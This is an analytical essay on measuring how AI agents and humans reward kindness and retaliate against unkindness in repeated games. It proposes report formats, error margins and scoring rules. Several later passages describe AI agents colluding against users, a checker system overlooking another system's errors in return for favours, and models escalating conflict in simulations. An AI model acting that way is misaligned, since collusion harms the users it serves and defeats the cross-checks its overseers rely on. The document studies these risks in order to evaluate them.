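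Both kindness terms can be negative, so their product is positive when both players are kind or both are unkind. The nonnegative parameter *θ* sets how much a player cares about matching the other's treatment. The same *θ* applies to kindness and unkindness, so a player who is willing to pay to reward must also be willing to pay to retaliate.

Suppose that changing the partner's payoff by *a* costs the player *a*²/2. If the partner's kindness is *k*, the player maximises *θak* − *a*²/2 and chooses *a* = *θk*. The predicted responses to −1, 0 and +1 are then −*θ*, 0 and *θ*. The best-fitting *θ* is 0.4 for both the agent that only rewards and the agent that only retaliates, and the model fits them equally badly. The straight line at least gave the two agents different intercepts, but this model has no intercept. More data would not help, because the model assumes that the two dispositions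 are equally strong, which is what the experiment should test.

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), which formally models partners who both cooperate and compete, does include a baseline. When a partner's cooperation falls below that baseline, an actor reduces its own cooperation by an amount that depends on its "reciprocity sensitivity". But the model derives this sensitivity from how much the actor depends on its partner, so here too the strength of retaliation is assumed rather than estimated from behaviour.

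### Separate parameters for kindness and unkindness

Even two separate slopes do not show that a player is responding to how the partner behaved. In the moonlighting game, the players' balances stay equal only if A does nothing. A player B who cared only about equality would spend as much on punishment as A took, and return twice what A gave. The slopes would be 3 below zero and 2 above, even though this player would do the same if a coin had chosen A's act. Most of those who punished a taker ended up with about the same balance as A, so the moonlighting data can't rule out a concern for equality as the explanation.

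Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, separate concern about unequal payoffs from reciprocity, and positive from negative reciprocity. Their utility function is

utility = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff,

where *w*, the weight on the partner's payoff, is the sum of whichever of these parameters apply:

- *α* if the player has less than the partner
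- *β* if the player has more than the partner
- *γ* if the partner has been kind
- *δ* if the partner has been unkind.

With a neutral partner, *w* is *α* or *β*. Reward is *γ*, the weight that kindness adds, and retaliation is −*δ*, the weight that unkindness takes away. Models with one reciprocity parameter are the special case in which *γ* equals −*δ*.

To estimate these parameters, the experimenters gave students in Zurich 117 choices between two divisions of money, X and Y. In 39 of them, the partner had no choice to make. The other 78 repeated those choices after a kind or an unkind move, in which the partner had turned down a third division, Z. These are two of the examples, with the student's points first:

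| Partner's move | Z (turned down) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 550, 530 | 1050, 270 | 690, 390 |
| Unkind | 590, 880 | 450, 1020 | 210, 720 |

In the kind example, the partner gives up points so that the student can have more. The student can reward this by choosing Y, giving up 360 points so that the partner gets 120 more. In the unkind example, the partner makes the student worse off for a chance at 1,020 points. The student can retaliate by choosing Y, giving up 240 points to reduce the partner's payoff by 300. X and Y have the same payoffs as in the version where the partner had no choice, so a student who chooses differently between the two versions must be responding to the partner's move.

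The cost of helping or harming varies from choice to choice, and the point at which a student switches from X to Y reveals *w*. Choosing Y in the kind example makes sense only if *w* is above 3/4. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model makes the choice a matter of probability:

probability of Y = 1/(1 + exp(−*σ*[utility of Y − utility of X])),

where a larger *σ* means more consistent choices. With the estimates for all the students together, the partner's kindness raises the probability of Y in this example only from about 2 to 4 percent. A single expensive choice would therefore reveal very little, which is why the experiment needs many prices.

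Students answered the same questions in February and again in May 2010, and Bruhin and colleagues analysed the 160 who came both times and answered consistently enough. They estimated the parameters for everyone together and for three types of people, which a statistical procedure found in the data:

| Group | Share (%) | *γ*, February | *γ*, May | *δ*, February | *δ*, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
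| Everyone | 100 | 0.072 | 0.029 | −0.042 | −0.043 |
| Strongly altruistic | 36–41 | 0.151 | 0.099 | −0.053 | −0.082 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47–54 | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.027 | −0.019 |
| Averse to being behind | 10–12 | 0.170 | −0.028 | −0.077 | −0.015 |

The estimates in the bottom row are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The moderately altruistic type, about half of the students, retaliates slightly but does not reward. A model with one parameter cannot represent this combination.

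Across all participants, *γ* fell by more than half between February and May, while *δ* hardly changed. A combined index, *γ* − *δ*, would have fallen from 0.114 to 0.072 without showing that the whole change came from reward.

Results differ on whether people are more strongly disposed to reward or to retaliate. Punishment was the more consistent response in the moonlighting game, while Bruhin and colleagues' estimates favour reward in February and retaliation in May. Their test compares *γ* with *δ*, but these have opposite signs in anyone who both rewards and retaliates, so the relevant comparison is between *γ* and −*δ*.

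The estimates also show that people can retaliate by being less generous, without doing harm. In February, the average student who had less than their partner would pay about 9 cents to give a neutral partner a dollar, 18 cents if the partner had been kind and 4 cents if the partner had been unkind. An experimenter who counted only harmful acts would have missed this retaliation.

Conversely, people may harm others without retaliating. The February estimate of *α* for the type that is averse to being behind is −0.437, so such a person would pay up to about 30 cents to reduce a richer partner's payoff by a dollar, even if the partner had done nothing wrong. (Bruhin and colleagues give 78 cents, which does not follow from their utility function.) The same reduction costs 33 cents in the moonlighting game, so someone of this type comes close to punishing takers merely for being richer.

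The design classes each of the partner's moves as kind or unkind without measuring the degree, so it yields one number for responses to kindness and one for responses to unkindness, whereas the moonlighting game yields a curve. The estimates also carry over imperfectly to other games. In a separate set of trust games, in which students could repay a partner who had trusted them, the moderately altruistic students and those averse to being behind repaid trust more often than their estimates implied. A *γ* near zero in one kind of choice therefore does not prove that a person never rewards kindness.

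### Language models in games with reward and punishment

Several studies of language models use parts of these designs, and some cover only one direction. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games, in which a player can reward trust but cannot punish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a test of punishment alone. The model and its partner start with 100 points each. The model is told that it gave 50 points, which were doubled in the transfer, and that its partner gave nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.

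At that stage the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. Punishment costs 20 cents per dollar removed, less than the 30 cents that a person who dislikes being behind would pay even if the partner had not been unkind. A model that pays may therefore be retaliating or reducing the gap. Offering it the same option at the same balances, but with a partner who had no chance to give, would distinguish the two motives.

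Other studies cover both directions but have no clear neutral point. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a trust game and an ultimatum game, in which a model can reject an unfair offer, leaving both sides with nothing. The two games have different payoffs, so a researcher can't subtract a response in one from a response in the other. The paper also uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, and the second player's responses give *p* and *q* but not *n*.

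*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses the same reward and punishment rates as the moonlighting game. After a round of contributions to a common fund, a model can spend a token to raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. A researcher could plot these tokens against each member's contribution and look for a change in slope. But no contribution is obviously neutral, and the models choose whether to join the group that allows rewards and punishments, so those that join may not be typical.

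*Alignment Revisited* (2025) classifies models' choices as positively reciprocal, negatively reciprocal or neutral, using four basic prompts and 23 variants with added context. These labels show the direction of a choice but not how much the model would pay to make it.

The most developed attempt to estimate a utility function is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave models personas with 24 sets of priorities and had them play a game about contributing to a public good, one about a shared risk and one about a shared resource. The models also completed 15 standard tests of preferences, including one based on Bruhin and colleagues' work.

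Abels and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated several ways a model may fail to act on those preferences, such as planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action or choosing at random. Without the estimate for repetition, a researcher could mistake a model's tendency to repeat actions for a preference.

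But the utility function contains neither *γ* nor *δ*. If a model contributes less after others have contributed little, the drop will appear in the estimates as something else, such as dislike of inequality or an expectation about what the others will do next. Adding the two parameters would allow a direct test if the models also faced the same choices with partners who had not acted.

Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models behaved in the three games, although estimates from one game did help to predict behaviour in the others. Even a clean estimate of *γ* and *δ* from one-off choices might therefore be of little use in predicting how a model treats a partner it meets repeatedly.

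## How to report and score the two dispositions

Most of the indices in these cases become usable once the experimenter publishes a few more numbers. In the table below, *x* is again the partner mix and *y* is the agent's own cooperation rate.

| Index | What it measures | Opposite agents it merges | Shifts with partner mix? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference index, *p* − *q* | Strength of response to the partner's last move | Rewarding and retaliating; always-cooperate and always-defect | No | *q* and *n* |
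| Correlation with the partner's last move | How nearly the agent's moves coincide with its partner's previous ones | Rewarding and retaliating, if *x* is 1/2 | Yes | *x*, *y* and *n* |
| Similarity to tit-for-tat | Share of moves that tit-for-tat would also have made | Rewarding and retaliating, if *x* is 1/2 | Yes | *x*, *y* and *n* |
| Retaliation item plus forgiveness item | Defection after defection, plus return to cooperation | Rewarding and retaliating | No | Each item separately, and *n* |
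| Raw retaliation rate, 1 − *q* | Defection after defection | Always-defect and tit-for-tat | No | *p* and *n* |
| Slope of the payoff line | Rise in the partner's payoff as the agent's rises | Extortionate and generous programs | No | Baseline payoff and *n* |
| Cooperation with generous minus extortionate programs | Difference in cooperation between two sets of partners | Always-cooperate and always-defect | Yes, through the choice of programs | Both cooperation rates and *n* |
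| Profile with *p* and *q* only | Cooperation after kindness and after unkindness | Purely rewarding and purely retaliating agents with the same *p* and *q* | No | *n* |
| One slope for graded acts | Average response to better treatment | Purely rewarding and purely retaliating | Yes | Neutral response, and a slope on each side of it |

The "no" in the fourth column applies only to reactive agents whose partners both cooperate and defect often enough for *p* and *q* to be estimated.

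Readers can sometimes repair a published index themselves. If a study gives the similarity to tit-for-tat along with both players' cooperation rates, then *p* and *q* follow from

similarity − *y* = (1 − *x*)(1 − 2*q*)

similarity + *y* = 2*xp* + (1 − *x*).

With a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time, the rewarding agent has a similarity of 0.967 and a cooperation rate of 0.933. The first equation then gives the correct *q* of 1/3, but no such calculation recovers *n*. If the study had rounded the similarity and cooperation rate to 0.97 and 0.93, the equation would have given a *q* of 0.30.

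### A minimum report

A report needs at least the following items to support a conclusion about safety:

- the neutral rate, and how the experimenter measured it
- reward and retaliation, each with an interval
- the number of neutral, kind and unkind acts behind these figures
- the partner mix
- reward and retaliation after the agent's own cooperation, and again after its own defection.

Suppose an experimenter observes each of the two agents in the worked example after 150 neutral, 150 kind and 150 unkind acts, and the counts match the agents' true rates. The last column of the table gives the same report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated from Affonso's counts, using the opening move for the neutral rate.

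| | Rewarding agent | Retaliating agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rate (%) | 33 (26 to 41) | 67 (59 to 74) | 63 (49 to 74) |
| Reward (points) | 67 (58 to 74) | 0 (−11 to 11) | 0 (−13 to 15) |
| Retaliation (points) | 0 (−11 to 11) | 67 (58 to 74) | 62 (49 to 74) |
| Neutral, kind and unkind acts | 150, 150, 150 | 150, 150, 150 | 56, 261, 243 |
| Kind acts as a share of kind and unkind | 50% | 50% | 52% |
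| Reward after own cooperation, own defection | 67, 67 | 0, 0 | Not given |
| Retaliation after own cooperation, own defection | 0, 0 | 67, 67 | Not given |

Each interval for reward or retaliation combines the Wilson margins of two rates by taking the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro closely matches the retaliating agent, although announcing the last round lowers its *p* and so hides some reward.

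Gemini's difference index is 62 points, with an interval of 56 to 68. This interval is less than half as wide as the one for reward because an error in *n* doesn't affect *r*. But if the estimate of *n* is 5 points too high, reward comes out 5 points too low and retaliation 5 points too high. Since reward and retaliation are both calculated from *n*, an experimenter on a fixed budget should spend more of it on neutral acts. If the three rates are about equally variable, the best division is 41 percent neutral acts and 29 percent each of kind and unkind ones.

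The intervals in the table, like Affonso's, are too narrow for real models. Resampling whole games, as Han and colleagues do, is safer. Han and colleagues also drop any combination of model, language and payoff scale in which one of the four possible previous outcomes occurred fewer than 30 times, which leaves 212 of 250 combinations.

The report should also include how unreadable answers were treated. Affonso excludes them, while Han and colleagues record a defection after three failed attempts to read a move and cap how often this may happen at 2 percent. If a model gives more unreadable answers after hostile acts, the second method will count some of them as retaliation.

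The report also lets a reader work out how often an agent would cooperate with other partners. For a reactive agent the answer lies on the line *q* + *rx*:

| Partner mix (*x*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding agent cooperates | 33% | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Retaliating agent cooperates | 0% | 7% | 33% | 60% | 67% |

On a graph, the two agents appear as parallel lines with slope *r*, and the rewarding agent's line is 33 points higher. Each line has height *q* at its left end and *p* at its right end, so marking *n* on the vertical axis shows both dispositions. The rewarding agent's *n* is level with the left end of its line, and the retaliating agent's *n* is level with the right end.

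### Enough kind, neutral and unkind acts

If a partner never defects, the experimenter should report retaliation as unmeasured, not as zero. Longer games don't always help. Two rewarding agents that open at their neutral rate soon settle into constant cooperation, so each meets only two defections on average, however long they play. Two retaliating agents likewise meet only two cooperative acts each. Collecting 150 instances of the rarer act from one agent in self-play would take about 75 games.

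Even when the partner does defect, an agent may retaliate without the test detecting it. If an agent defects after an unkind act with probability *u*, the chance of seeing no defection in *N* independent exposures is (1 − *u*)^*N*. This chance is 5 percent when *u* is about 3/*N*, so 3/*N* is the approximate upper 95 percent limit. Thirty exposures without a defection rule out rates above about 10 percent, and 300 rule out rates above about 1 percent. Retaliation, *n* − *q*, can't exceed 1 − *q*, so the same limit applies to it.

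The 3/*N* rule applies only to an agent that never defected after an unkind act. The rewarding agent defects after two thirds of unkind acts, the same rate as with neutral partners, so its retaliation is the difference between two uncertain rates. With 150 unkind and 150 neutral exposures, the margin of error on that difference is 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 680 of each.

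Scripted partners can supply the exposures. The experimenter writes out the partner's acts in advance, for example ten kind, ten neutral and ten unkind ones in random order, and the partner follows the script whatever the agent does. Fifteen such games give 150 exposures to each type of act. Every agent then faces the same mix of acts, and the partner can't make an agent look reciprocal by copying its moves.

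A scripted partner doesn't react to what the agent does, so an agent that notices this has no selfish reason to treat it well or badly. Games with a scripted partner may therefore understate how strongly the agent would reward or retaliate against a partner it could influence. An experimenter who wants to measure both cases can add a second set of games with a responsive partner and report the two sets separately.

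A script with neutral acts needs a game that allows them, such as the moonlighting game. The agent also needs graded responses. If its neutral response is near 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, it has room to reward or retaliate. Checking the neutral response in a small pilot before choosing the payoffs would avoid an expensive test that could not detect reward.

Varying the prompt is more informative than repeating it. When Han and colleagues reran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four payoff scales, its cooperation rates differed from the first run by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Across all ten of their payoff scales, its cooperation rate varied by 19 points. A narrow interval from a single prompt can therefore give a false sense of precision.

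### Limits, losses and forecasts

The simplest way to score an agent is to set a separate limit for each disposition. A company might require the upper end of the retaliation interval to be below 20 points and the upper end of the reward interval to be below 50. The rewarding agent would pass on retaliation and fail on reward, while the retaliating agent would do the opposite. With a single limit on *r*, both agents would pass or both would fail. Using the upper ends of the intervals also prevents an agent from passing because of too little testing.

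Limits don't help a company choose between two agents that both pass, or that both fail. For that it can calculate an expected loss. Let *a* be the cost of defecting on a partner that has just cooperated, *e* the cost of defecting on one that has just defected (which may escalate a quarrel), and *v* the cost of cooperating with one that has just defected (which may invite exploitation). Then

expected loss per round = *xa*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *x*)[*e*(1 − *q*) + *vq*].

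| Costs | Partner mix (*x*) | Rewarding agent | Retaliating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation is worse (*a* = 1, *e* = 4, *v* = 1) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Exploitation is worse (*a* = 1, *e* = 1, *v* = 4) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If escalation is the main worry, the rewarding agent is better in both rows. If exploitation is the main worry, the retaliating agent is better only when partners cooperate less than three quarters of the time. With friendlier partners, it loses more by defecting on cooperators than it gains by being firm with defectors.

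The formula leaves out strangers, so a company whose agent meets many of them should add a term for the loss from defecting on a neutral partner, multiplied by 1 − *n*. The formula also treats *x* as fixed, although real partners may cooperate more or less depending on how the agent treats them.

A third approach scores the report instead of the agent, by asking how well a reader could use it to predict the agent's next move. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of cooperation and what happened, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. Lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

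*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

No forecaster can avoid the first part. The second part is the extra loss from a wrong forecast, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

Now take a forecaster who knows only *r*, and suppose *r* is zero or more. The agent's *q* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *r*, so the forecaster guesses the middle, (1 − *r*)/2, and adds *r* to get a guess for *p*. Both guesses are wrong by the same amount, which is at most (1 − *r*)/2. The extra loss can therefore be as high as

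((1 − *r*)/2)²

whatever the partner mix. At an *r* of 0 this is 0.25, which is the loss from predicting 50 percent for an agent that always cooperates or always defects. If all values of *q* in the range are equally likely, the average extra loss is (1 − *r*)²/12, a third of the maximum.

| Agent | *r* | Guess for *q* | True *q* | Extra loss | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.011 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 0.235 | 0.245 |
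| DeepSeek R1 | 0.279 | 0.36 | 0.228 | 0.018 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.291 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.126 |
| Rewarding agent | 0.667 | 0.17 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Retaliating agent | 0.667 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.883 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

(The language models' rates are Affonso's, treated here as their true probabilities.)

For GPT-5 Nano, the index is almost useless because the forecaster would predict cooperation about half the time from a model that hardly ever cooperates. For Opus 4.6, the index is nearly as good as knowing *p* and *q*. Predicting how an agent treats a neutral partner is harder. If *n* lies between *q* and *p*, a forecaster who knows *p* and *q* and guesses their midpoint can have an extra loss of up to (*r*/2)². This maximum grows with *r*, reaching 0.19 for Opus 4.6 and 0.25 for tit-for-tat, whose friendly and suspicious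 versions differ only in their first move.

Experimenters should calculate the Brier score separately for rounds after kind acts, unkind acts and any neutral ones. Suppose a forecaster ignores the partner's acts and always gives the retaliating agent a 2/3 chance of cooperating. With a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time, the pooled score is 0.244, not much worse than the best possible score of 0.2. After unkind acts alone, the score is 0.444, while a perfect forecaster would score 0. Unkind acts are too rare for this failure to raise the pooled score much, but the rounds after them may matter most for safety.

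A good Brier score doesn't mean that the agent is safe. An agent that retaliates every time is very easy to predict.

### Checking a score before using it

Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns reward into retaliation and vice versa. Researchers can therefore test a proposed score by calculating it once with *p*, *q*, *n* and *x*, and again with 1 − *q*, 1 − *p*, 1 − *n* and 1 − *x*. If the two results agree for every agent, the score cannot separate reward from retaliation.

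Separate limits pass this check because the figures for reward and retaliation swap. The expected loss passes with most choices of loss values, but not all. If a company assigns equal losses to defecting on a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, and no loss to defecting on a defector, the expected loss is proportional to *x*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *x*)*q*, the share of moves where the agent departs from tit-for-tat. The company has then unintentionally recreated the similarity index, and the rewarding and retaliating agents tie when *x* is 1/2.

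Passing isn't enough, because an agent's plain cooperation rate also passes, even though it measures neither disposition. Two further comparisons catch most of the remaining problems. A reward score should be zero for an agent that always cooperates. A score for either disposition should differ between two agents that share a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.2 but have neutral rates of 0.2 and 0.9.

### Retaliation as escalation and as deterrence

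A high retaliation score may be good or bad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names vengefulness as a disposition that developers might try to reduce through training. It also describes how conflict can spread when agents share a resource. One agent takes too much, others respond by taking more, and the resource runs out sooner. In a 2024 benchmark it reviews, even the most advanced of 15 language models kept such a resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

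People who take more from a shared stock after someone else has taken too much may be retaliating, but they may also be trying to get some of what is left. An experimenter could separate the two motives by adding a condition in which the stock shrinks by the same amount through bad luck.

Another example is a simulation in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models escalated at times, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. If a model is hostile before anyone has provoked it, the problem is a low neutral rate rather than retaliation, and a limit on retaliation would not catch it. These models are also too old to be good evidence about current ones.

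Low retaliation doesn't guarantee short quarrels either. When two copies of a reactive agent play each other, one accidental defection lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by *r*. That lowers the first agent's chance in the round after by *r*², and so on. The accident therefore costs the pair

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*)

further acts of cooperation on average. With an *r* of 2/3 the pair loses two, and with an *r* of 0.9 it loses nine. The formula applies equally to the rewarding agent, which has no retaliation at all but withdraws its reward after a defection. For judging how long a quarrel will last, then, *r* is the right number and retaliation alone is not.

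The case for retaliation is that other agents can exploit partners that never respond to bad treatment. Tewolde and colleagues provide some evidence. In their one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, while the other models almost always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and was the only one of six models below zero. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, GPT-4o's payoff against the resulting population fell to −0.34.

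Repeating the games changed this. The average payoff was 0.59 in an evenly mixed population and 0.99 after users had switched. Repetition allows both reward and retaliation, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the change. In theory, retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable among selfish players if everyone cooperates from the start and defects after any breach, possibly forever. Such players never reward anything if the opening move counts as neutral behaviour.

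Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about commitments, which an AI agent could use to make threats or to defend against them. Small language models have sometimes exploited the most trustworthy strangers, so a forgiving agent faces some risk.

An experimenter needs to see how an agent responds to a single defection by an otherwise kind partner to judge the danger of escalation, and how it responds to a partner that keeps defecting to judge deterrence. An agent that forgives the single defection but resists the repeated ones would be safer on both counts than an agent with the same moderate *q* in both cases, but averaging over all defections could give the two agents the same score.

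### Reward as cooperation and as collusion

Rewarding kindness can help two agents work together, which is usually what their users want. But Hammond and colleagues warn of collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems that people do not want. They cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one competitor.

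A fuel station that keeps its price high is kind to its rival at drivers' expense. If the rival's algorithm responds by keeping its own price high, a reciprocity test would count that as reward. Profit margins don't show whether the algorithms rewarded high prices or punished low ones. Someone with the price records could compare how an algorithm responds when a rival raises its price, cuts it, or leaves it unchanged.

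A low reward score would not rule out collusion, because retaliation against price cuts can sustain it just as well. A partner's incentive to cooperate depends on *r*, regardless of who else the cooperation harms.

The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 in the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues is good in a game where cooperation benefits everyone affected, but the same pressure could favour collusion in a market. The models' explanations fit this concern, since the models mostly cited their own payoff and strategic stability and only occasionally mentioned reciprocity in repeated games. Agents that cooperate because it benefits them may also collude when that benefits them, though explanations are weak evidence of how a model makes its decisions.

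Collusion would also weaken some safety methods. Hammond and colleagues point out that several rely on AI systems not cooperating, for instance when one system checks another's work. A checker that returns favours might overlook errors by a system that had overlooked the checker's errors.

A high reward score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states who, if anyone, loses when the agent cooperates. Evaluators can test whether this matters to an agent by running two versions of the same game. In one version cooperation harms nobody, and in the other each cooperative act takes points from the user the agent serves. A safe agent's *p* should fall sharply in the second version. If it stays the same, the agent is putting its partner ahead of its user.

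### Ranking agents

A fair objection to a report with half a dozen entries is that buyers and leaderboards need one number to rank agents. For some purposes, one number is enough. The difference index correctly ranks agents by how much of a partner's extra cooperation they return, or by how long a quarrel between two copies of an agent will last. Expected loss ranks agents for a company that has stated its costs and its mix of partners.

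A ranking meant to serve every purpose is problematic. Tewolde and colleagues argue that in games like these, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. In their public goods game with enforceable contracts, Qwen3-30B was second best of six models in an evenly mixed population, but second worst once users had switched to better-performing models.

Rankings can also depend on which behaviour a benchmark scores. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale ranked fourth of 11 models for its moves, first for its stated reasoning and last for its messages. Averaging the three would hide its weakness in messages, which matters a great deal if the agent has to negotiate.

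A leaderboard based on *r* could also do some harm by encouraging developers to build agents that retaliate more readily. A developer can raise an agent's *r* by making it retaliate more, and if the agent already cooperates with nearly everyone, there is no other way to raise it.

A safer default is to rank one agent above another only if it is at least as good on every item that matters to the buyer and better by more than the margin of error on at least one. This rule would leave many pairs unranked, including the rewarding and retaliating agents. A leaderboard that publishes *p*, *q* and *n* with their intervals could let buyers rank those pairs by entering their own costs and partner mix.
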